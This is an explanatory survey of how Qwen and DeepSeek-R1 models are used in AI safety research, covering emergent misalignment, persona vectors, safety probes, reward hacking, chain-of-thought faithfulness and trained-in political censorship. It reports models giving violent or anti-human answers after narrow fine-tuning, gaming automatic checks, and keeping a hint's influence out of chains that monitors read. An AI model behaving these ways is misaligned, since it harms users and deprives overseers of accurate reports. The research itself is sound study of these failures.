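A model becomes more useful to researchers as more people study it. Someone who wants to check or extend a published result needs the same model, and a group that has already written code for one family saves weeks by staying with it. These advantages slowed the move away from Llama, and they now encourage researchers to use Qwen. New work on reinforcement learning, for example, is easiest to compare with earlier work if it also uses Qwen.

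Interpretability researchers have more reason than most to stay with one model family, because a sparse autoencoder works for only one layer of one model. Google had already published a large set of autoencoders for Gemma 2. In spring 2026 Alibaba published a set for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, with between 1.7B and 35B parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has 14 groups of autoencoders and covers every layer of each model.

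Few university labs could produce a set of autoencoders like Alibaba's. Each group for Qwen3 8B contains 36 autoencoders, one per layer, and each autoencoder has about 65,000 directions of 4,096 numbers. If each autoencoder has one matrix to split the activations and another to rebuild them, as is usual, a group has about 19 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model. According to Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba trained the autoencoders on 500 million tokens from the models' pretraining data. Outsiders could not have done this because the data are private.

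The Qwen team demonstrated the tools on a common fault, in which a model mixes Chinese into an English answer. They ranked the directions by how active they were during the faulty answer, found one associated with Chinese text and suppressed it, after which the model answered only in English. They also penalized such directions during fine-tuning to make the fault rarer. For safety, they used the directions to detect toxic text in several languages and to find kinds of harmful request missing from the training data, then wrote new examples to fill the gaps.

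Alibaba trained the autoencoders on base models, except for the 27B version of Qwen3.5. That suits research on what a model learns in pretraining. But refusal and most of an assistant's manner come from post-training, and autoencoders trained on a base model may miss or blur what post-training adds. A researcher studying refusals in Qwen3 8B would first have to check that the autoencoders still reconstruct the post-trained model's activations accurately.

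Qwen-Scope came out about a year after Qwen had become the default, so it does not explain the original move. But it removes one of the main reasons interpretability researchers had to prefer Gemma, especially those who want to study newer models.

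## Safety findings made on Qwen, and whether they hold in other families

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model has learned one narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money or arguing for wiping out humanity. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. Among the open-weight models they tried, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which is specialised for programming.

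Because GPT-4o is closed, research into the causes relies on open-weight models, often Qwen. Its conclusions apply more widely only if other model families respond to the same training in the same way.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the questions asked. For GPT-4o, Betley and colleagues reported 20% on eight questions chosen after seeing the answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) therefore gave GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models the same test. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two copies' average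 scores was the measure of emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open-weight model twice, with different random seeds, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant gap both times. DeepSeek-V3.1's gaps were 3.06 and 4.42. Qwen3-235B's were 1.02 and 1.21, about half of GPT-4o's 2.38. Llama 3.1 70B showed a significant gap in only one run.

These figures can't establish that Chinese models are especially prone to the effect, because every open-weight model above 200 billion parameters in the study was Chinese, so size and origin cannot be separated. GPT-4o is American, and Schreiber and Goldstein put its size at about 200 billion, based on an outside estimate. Across all 13 models, larger size went with a larger gap (a correlation of 0.67), though the biggest models account for most of that. The length of training also mattered. If training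 had stopped after 8 of the 40 steps, none of the affected open-weight models would have shown a significant gap.

The training data made an even bigger difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues had already replaced code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, some of them very small. So emergent misalignment occurs in several families, but insecure code is an unreliable way to produce it in open-weight models.

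### One procedure for eight models

The most direct comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets with the same settings, then tested each on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, the score is

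Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. A model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it has moved half of the way from 20% to 100%. The table gives the average over all eight behaviours, along with three of the individual scores. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user regardless of the facts.

| Model | Developer's country | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
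|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | France | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3 8B | China | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | United States | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 4B | United States | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3 32B | China | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
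| Qwen3.8 27B | China | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have similar averages, but the Gemma 3 models shifted more towards deception and the Qwen3 models more towards sycophancy. A researcher who studied only Qwen3 would underestimate how far this kind of training can push a model towards deception.

The results in the top and bottom rows are harder to interpret. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on general ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be simple mistakes. Qwen3.8 barely changed, possibly because of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which modified the attention mechanism in only 16 of this model's 64 layers. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

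### Whether the internal explanation carries over

Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets acquire nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations. If so, one steering vector might remove the misalignment, whichever dataset caused it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this in Qwen2.5 32B and Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

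In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen, the directions from medical advice and a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences had a similarity of 0.80, which fell to −0.12 when Li and colleagues rewrote the aesthetic answers as computer code. The shared direction therefore depends on the format of the training data, and in both families it was absent when only one of the two datasets was code. Removing the wrong direction can also make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, and 15.3% after Li and colleagues removed the direction taken from insecure code.

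Li and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes a model's response to a prompt more when the prompt lies closer to the training data in the original model's activations. Greater distance predicted less misalignment in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The models tested included ones from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families.

In another test, they appended random tokens to prompts, which changed how misaligned the answers were, and checked whether the misalignment direction predicted the changes. The correlation was 0.69 in Qwen3.5 27B but −0.06 in Gemma 3 27B, which was fine-tuned on the same insecure code. Researchers who tested only the Qwen model would have had good reason to trust the method.

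### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes how to extract one and tests the method on models including Qwen2.5 7B. Researchers give the model some system prompts that tell it to show the trait and others that tell it to avoid the trait. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that clearly show or clearly lack the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Researchers use it to steer the model, monitor fine-tuning and filter training data.

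Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, repeated the persona-vector method on two fully open models, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. In Olmo, the vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. The study could not have used Qwen, which has no public intermediate checkpoints.

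How well the vectors work differs more between families. *Persona Vectors* computes each vector as a simple difference of averages. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares this method with four other ways of computing a fixed vector, scoring how strongly the trait appears while the text stays coherent. On Qwen2.5 7B the simple vector scored 74.8, slightly better than all four alternatives, but on Llama 3.1 8B it scored 49.8 while the alternatives scored 88 to 89. Its lead on Qwen also depended on the test setting, since it came last on both models when the vectors were compared at the level of coherence that ordinary prompting produces.

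*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It labelled a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if a vector could bring it out, and intractable if the method failed. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models. On 17 traits relevant to therapists, the two models had the same number in each category and differed only in which one was intractable.

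Of 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3 and none were intractable. In gpt-oss, seven were steerable and four were intractable. Evil was missing from the gpt-oss count because the model refused to write the examples needed to build the vector. Zeng and colleagues got around this by taking the vector from a version of gpt-oss that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, and it also worked in the original model. Post-training probably explains part of the gap between Qwen3 and gpt-oss, but the models also differ in size and family. gpt-oss was also the judge, so it scored its own answers.

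### Two results from 2026

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked how accurate a probe will be before anyone builds it. They defined error as 1 minus AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An error of 0.5 is guessing. On seven sizes of Qwen2.5, with a million labelled examples, the error of a probe for false statements followed

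*E*(*N*) = 0.15 × *N*^−0.22

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model multiplies the error by 0.86.

Wu and Wei then tested 13 models from four other families. The same kind of formula fitted each family, but each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.89 in Olmo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. Making a model ten times larger would therefore cut the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5, 39% in Qwen2.5 and 21% in Ministral 3. Olmo 3 is weak evidence for the formula, since it had only two sizes and a line fits any two points.

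The number of labels a probe needs also differs between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5. In Wu and Wei's formula, a probe needs *B*/√*N* labels to get halfway from guessing to its best possible error. *B* is 3,400 for Qwen2.5 and 400 for Qwen3.5, so a 9B model would need about 1,130 labels with the first constant and about 130 with the second. Anyone planning a monitoring system for another model can use the form of the law found on Qwen2.5 but has to measure the constants again.

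The other result concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a setting that allowed such cheating and then tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The hacking rate in Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.03 to 0.38 after reinforcement learning. The rate in Qwen3 8B was still 0.03 after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that the tendency varies "across model families", but all three models in this comparison are Qwen models.

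Relying on Qwen can also hide an effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning led to broad misalignment. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a Qwen2.5 14B model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, up from 20.9. Yet only 0.8 to 1.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.45% before. Taylor and colleagues had also found little or no broad misalignment in Qwen3 models after such training. The weak effect may be due to Qwen itself, or to fine-tuning on examples instead of letting the model discover the cheats itself. Finding out which would require running the same experiment on another open-weight family.

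### Why several Qwen models are not independent tests

Alibaba trained all the Qwen3 models on the same 36 trillion tokens and distilled the smaller ones from larger ones, so a quirk in the data or in the largest model could turn up in every size. Testing a hypothesis on seven Qwen models of different sizes therefore gives weaker evidence than seven independent tests would.

Successive versions also overlap. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to clean up text extracted from documents and to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's pretraining. *LLM DNA* (2025) found that a family tree built only from models' behavior largely matches their real ancestry, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

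Under a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* results with an average correlation of ρ with one another carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent results. Results from seven models with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore be worth about 1.75 independent results. Nobody has measured ρ for safety findings, and it surely differs from one finding to another.

Some evidence suggests that model families can differ less from each other than versions within a family do. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often AI agents running businesses sent misaligned emails. The rates had a standard deviation of 10.0 percentage points between versions of one family, but only 2.2 points between family averages. Part of this gap is a statistical artefact, because averaging over several versions evens out their differences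 and some models sent only a few dozen emails. In Domingues and colleagues' table, scores differ much more between generations than between sizes within a generation. Gemma 3 4B and 12B scored 0.217 and 0.220, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.079. A newer Qwen generation may therefore be a more informative second test than another size of the same generation.

### Whether the developer's country matters

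One argument that findings made on Qwen will hold in other families is that they are about how neural networks learn. Alibaba, Google and Meta all pretrain similar networks on vast amounts of human text and then turn them into assistants, so training on insecure code should have the same effect on a model from any of them.

The numbers mostly support this. In Domingues and colleagues' test, the Chinese models averaged 0.22 and the Western ones 0.21 when Ministral and Qwen3.8, the two models with doubtful scores, are left out. With them included, the three Chinese models averaged 0.14 and the five Western ones 0.28. Wu and Wei's multipliers don't group by country either. Qwen3.5 is closest to Google's Gemma 4, and Qwen2.5 is closer to Ai2's Olmo 3 than to Qwen3.5. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the American GPT-4o fell between DeepSeek and Qwen.

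Effects found in Qwen have usually appeared in other models too, but their size, their form and the best method for detecting them have often differed, so testing a single family may not be enough. A model's country of origin could still matter through political training, but none of these experiments was designed to test that.

### The cost of a second model

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the main experiment on one non-Qwen model of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B or Olmo 3 7B would suit a study of Qwen3 8B, and Gemma 3 27B or Olmo 3.1 32B would suit a study of Qwen3 32B. Each runs on the same hardware as the Qwen model it would be compared with.

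Zeng and colleagues' test of one trait at every chosen layer and strength took 9.6 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for Qwen3 8B, and 12.6 hours on a newer H200 for gpt-oss-20b. Ai2's figures for training Olmo 3 imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, adding gpt-oss to a study would cost about $75 for three traits and about $1,300 for all 53. Zeng and colleagues also propose a quick screen that runs the model without steering and needs about a thirtieth as many generated answers. Its results matched the full test's for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3 and 88.5% in gpt-oss.

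Researchers' time may cost more than the chips, because settings that work on Qwen may not work elsewhere. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3 8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss. Researchers have to check that the training or steering took hold in the second model before concluding that the effect is absent there. They also need at least two runs per model, or four for two models, because a single run of Llama 3.1 70B could have shown the effect or not, depending on the seed.

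Testing one more model can show that an effect is not peculiar to Qwen, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the effect is in other families. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3 8B looked as vulnerable as Gemma 3 12B but less than half as vulnerable as Ministral 3 14B, so if they had compared it with only one of these, the result would have depended on which one they chose.

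## DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models in the study of reasoning

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the leading reasoning model was OpenAI's o1. Outsiders had little way to study how o1 reasoned, because OpenAI published neither its chains of thought nor its training method. R1 performed about as well, solving 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek let anyone read R1's whole chain of thought, described how it had trained the model and released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, though it kept the training data private.

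*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) calls R1 the first highly capable reasoning model to give access to its chains of thought. Google's Gemini 2.5 soon showed its chains too, but Google did not release the weights. Few university groups can run a model as large as R1, so many studied the smaller distilled models that DeepSeek released with it. DeepSeek used a different method to train those models to reason, which limits what experiments on them can show about reasoning models in general.

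### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero (Guo, Yang et al., *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The company started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped the usual step of training it on example answers. Instead, it gave the model problems in areas such as maths and coding whose answers a program could check. Regardless of what the reasoning contained, an answer earned one reward for being correct and another, equally weighted, for placing the reasoning between two fixed markers.

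For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the reward *r* of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, *A* is about 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Because this applies to every token, a pointless or mistaken step also becomes more likely if the final answer is correct.

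Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length at about that point, which may explain part of the word's late rise.

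DeepSeek takes these results as evidence that a model can develop habits like checking its own work without examples to copy. But the base model had probably already seen such examples. According to the appendix, the base model's pretraining text contained a large amount of worked reasoning, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### R1

R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

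1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to imitate these few thousand examples.
2. It went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for reasoning in the language of the question.
3. The resulting model wrote a large number of new chains. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that led to correct answers, filtered out chains that mixed languages or had long paragraphs, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. A fresh copy of the base model learned to imitate all of these.
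4. That copy went through a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning, which in its last 400 steps also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The table shows how each stage changed two scores. AlpacaEval measures how well a model answers open-ended requests.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
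| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand rewritten chains | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with general rewards | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The final stage of training did little to improve R1's maths score. R1 could already reason almost as well after being trained to imitate the output of its earlier version, so even the full model acquired much of its reasoning by imitation.

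Some of DeepSeek's training choices affect how far researchers can rely on R1's chains of thought as a record of what the model is doing. The conversational tone, with its frequent "I", comes from the rewritten examples, and Guo and colleagues warn that it may lead people to trust the model more than they should. DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but based the harmlessness reward on both the answer and the reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks harmless could learn to leave harmful considerations out of it.

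### The six distilled models

DeepSeek said R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, not including the base model. To give others a cheaper option, it fine-tuned six existing models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third training stage. Nearly half the examples were maths problems and about a quarter were code.

| Distilled model | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.9% |
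| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 55.5% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 72.6% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70.0% |

DeepSeek did not train the distilled models with reinforcement learning, which would have rewarded them for solving problems. Guo and colleagues wrote that it could improve the models substantially, but left that to other researchers. The models therefore learned only to imitate the text in their training examples, including any political censorship in it. The reasoning they copied came only from chains that had reached a correct answer.

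How a model was trained matters for any study of why it reasons as it does. R1-Zero presumably learned to write "wait" and start again because chains that did so more often ended in a correct answer, whereas a distilled model learned it from examples that did so. The same computation could produce this behavior in both, but a researcher who has examined only the distilled model cannot know whether it does.

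DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 32B with reinforcement learning alone, as it had R1-Zero, and compared the result with the distilled model built on the same weights. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on the science test GPQA, while the model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% and 55.0%. Small laboratories had good reason to prefer the distilled models, which were much more capable for their size. But such a large gap in ability between two models built on the same weights makes it unsafe to assume that they work alike inside.

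### What researchers found in R1's own chains

Researchers who need only the text of R1's reasoning chains can study the full model through an API, as Marjanović and colleagues did for most of their experiments. They used GPT-4o to label 400 chains from four kinds of task, checked the labels by hand, and found a regular structure. R1 restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders that answer in a series of rounds before settling on a final one.

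Many of the later rounds repeat earlier ones, a pattern Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. When asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together, R1 got the correct answer, 720, in its first attempt, but then got 240 in two later rounds and 480 in another. It also often wrote that it was confident and then re-examined the same point, so these statements were a poor guide to whether it was about to stop.

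To study the effect of reasoning length, Marjanović and colleagues generated 50 chains for each of the 30 AIME problems and sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length. Accuracy generally rose with length up to a point and then fell. A model that has taken a wrong approach may keep going until it gives up, so the decline need not mean that long reasoning causes mistakes. In other cases, though, R1 found the right answer, wrongly rejected it while checking and ended with a different one. On easier school maths problems, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average, and the researchers could cut that by nearly half with little loss of accuracy.

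They also found that R1 was more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to give harmful information. They had little to compare R1's reasoning chains with, because OpenAI kept o1's hidden, and they noted that their findings might be specific to R1. They added that DeepSeek's selection and editing of the training data may have produced some of the human-like patterns.

### Experiments on the distilled models

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences in a chain of thought determine the final answer. They took one correct and one incorrect chain from the distilled Qwen 14B for each of ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

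Their method cuts the chain just before a sentence *S* and lets the model continue 100 times. It keeps the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning and compares their final answers with those of chains that include *S*. If *p*(*a*) is the share of chains with *S* that give answer *a*, and *q*(*a*) the share without it, the importance of the sentence is

Σ *q*(*a*) log [*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)]

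summed over all answers. Suppose 80% of chains with *S* give the right answer but only 40% of chains without it do, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. The importance is then about 0.38. If *S* makes no difference, it is 0.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, had the most influence. Calculations had less, apparently because an earlier plan had usually already determined them. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence to get an answer, gave the opposite ranking. It favours calculations because they come just before the model can answer. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first planned to count four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20 even with correct arithmetic. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits.

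Continuing from every sentence of 20 reasoning chains 100 times means generating close to 300,000 continuations, which would be very expensive with the full R1. The study also needed the weights to examine attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Bogdan and colleagues found that certain heads concentrate on a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and do so more strongly in the distilled model than in the ordinary Qwen 14B. They suggest that this may be a feature of reasoning models. But the distilled model learned to reason only by imitation, so the comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

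In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) controlled such behaviour directly. They had three distilled models, Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B, write chains of thought for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o marked where each model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. The steering vector for backtracking is the average activation during backtracking minus the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

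That is good evidence that a single direction in the activations can control backtracking in these models, but it is unclear whether the same is true of R1. Venhoff and colleagues describe their subject as the thinking mechanisms of DeepSeek-R1 and caption one illustration as steering R1's backtracking vector, but they steered only distilled models. The matching results from Qwen and Llama are also not independent, since both learned from the same 800,000 examples.

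They also stopped every chain at 1,000 tokens. The distilled Qwen 14B wrote chains of about 4,200 tokens on the harder problems in *Thought Anchors*, so the vectors may mostly reflect how models backtrack early in a chain.

### Whether the chain admits what influenced the answer

Reading a model's chain of thought to monitor it works only if the chain includes what influences the answer. The usual test plants a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model answers correctly without the hint but switches to B with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The faithfulness score is the share of such cases in which the chain includes an acknowledgement that the hint was used.

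*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that early tests found rates of acknowledging hints as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the full R1. R1 acknowledged hints more often, but at these rates someone reading its chains of thought would still have missed most of the cases where it used a hint.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and six types of hint. He concluded that faithfulness varies with a model's architecture, its training method and the type of hint. R1's 39% therefore can't be used to predict how another open model will behave. A distilled model could well differ from R1 because it learned to reason through a different kind of training.

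Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, also compared the chain with the final answer in 10,506 cases where one of the 12 models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the chain contained words related to the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. A monitor that read only final answers would have missed about two thirds of the cases.

Models differed greatly in how often they mentioned the hint in the chain of thought but left it out of the answer. Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, did so in 94.7% of cases, but Qwen3.5 27B did so in only 19.6%. The type of hint also mattered. When models gave in to a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both places in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was information they should not have had, they mentioned it only in the chain of thought in 62.7% of cases.

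These results measure something different from the 39% figure, although they seem much more encouraging, with the hint going unmentioned in only 11.8% of cases. Young searched for keywords in the second study, and a chain can mention a professor's opinion while claiming to ignore it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that keyword searches can mislead for this kind of reason, and uses a language model as the judge instead.

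That paper also disputes the test, arguing that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A summary of someone's reasoning may leave out one influence and still describe the other steps correctly. This is a strong objection to the view that a low score means the chain is made up. It matters less for safety monitoring, because a monitor needs to see the influence that the chain leaves out. The experiments used Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and no special reasoning training, so they don't settle the question for R1 or its successors.

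### Newer reasoning models

Researchers now have many open reasoning models to choose from, and R1 is no longer the obvious choice. Marjanović and colleagues later repeated their maths experiments on two newer models, the 235B Qwen3 Thinking model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In both models, they again found that accuracy rose with chain length and then fell, and that correct chains were shorter on average than incorrect ones.

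Their account of how a reasoning model works through a problem generalized less well. Qwen3 followed the same stages as R1, with the same "wait" and "hmm", and wrote even longer chains of thought. But gpt-oss wrote short, direct solutions without repeated rounds of reconsideration, so R1's style is only one way for a capable model to reason. The results of Bogdan, Venhoff and their colleagues on doubt and backtracking may not apply well to gpt-oss, whose chains contain far less of either.

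| Early finding | Model first studied | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when chains get very long | Full R1 | Confirmed in Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss-120b |
| Chains consist of repeated rounds of reconsideration | Full R1 | Holds for Qwen3 235B, not for gpt-oss-120b |
| Chains often hide the influence of a hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and full R1 | Varies widely across 12 open models; the measure itself is in dispute |

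According to Nathan Lambert, a group that replaced the distilled Qwen 14B with the newer Qwen3 14B would be studying another distilled model, so the problem of imitated reasoning would remain. Qwen3 32B would avoid this problem, and a small laboratory could still run it, but it has no public base model to compare it with. DeepSeek's later V3.1 is about as large as R1, so it has the same drawback for experiments on activations.

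Ai2's fully open Olmo 3 is better suited to separating the two kinds of reasoning, because it learned by imitation first and by reinforcement later. Researchers could extract a backtracking vector from each of the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning and test whether it works in the other. If the vectors were interchangeable, the results from R1's distilled models would be easier to trust. If not, researchers would have to repeat the early steering experiments on models trained by reinforcement learning.

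## How political censorship is trained into the weights

Chinese law makes companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for what their models write. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and require providers to keep output in line with "socialist core values" and to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

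In February 2024, a national standards committee turned these duties into tests. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (SAC/TC260, 2024) requires providers to keep one set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail, which gives developers a reason to train approved answers as well as refusals.

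DeepSeek had much to gain from complying. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met the Chinese premier in January 2025 and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services, according to a count cited by the China Media Project (2025).

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, not to weights that a university abroad downloads. A developer could comply by filtering text on its own servers and still release weights that were not trained to censor political topics. DeepSeek and Alibaba do filter text on their servers, but the weights they release also contain political censorship.

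### Filters on the server and training in the weights

Early press tests, such as one by Fortune (2025), used DeepSeek's own app and website, so they cannot separate the model's behaviour from that of a filter around it.

Filters sometimes leave recognisable traces. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek's API, which rejected four of them with the error message "Content Exists Risk". *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how thoroughly AI systems gather information, ran the 235B version of Qwen3 through Alibaba Cloud. The cloud filter blocked the articles on Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng at every step, so the model scored zero on them. Someone running the same weights on their own hardware would not encounter that filter.

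*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) showed that R1 censors itself even when people run it on their own hardware. The paper distinguishes "global" censorship, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon, which nearly all developers train, from "local" censorship, which reflects one developer's policies or political environment. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party did little to separate the two, because many of the prompts asked for something harmful and OpenAI's o3-mini also censored about 83% of the set.

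They therefore built their own set of questions. They derived 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, had GPT-4o write questions about them, and collected other questions from Twitter and Reddit. They dropped any question that o3-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe and kept those that R1 censored, about 10,030 in all. Because they kept only censored questions, the total does not show how often R1 censors political questions in general.

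In these cases R1 skipped its chain of thought. It gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government in 97.3% of them and refused in the other 2.7%. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

Naseh and colleagues also found the censorship in R1's distilled models. Qiu and colleagues note that the distilled Qwen models in that study censored far more often than the full R1 did in their own. The distilled Llama models would be a better test of whether censorship passes through distillation, because the Qwen models started from weights Alibaba had already trained.

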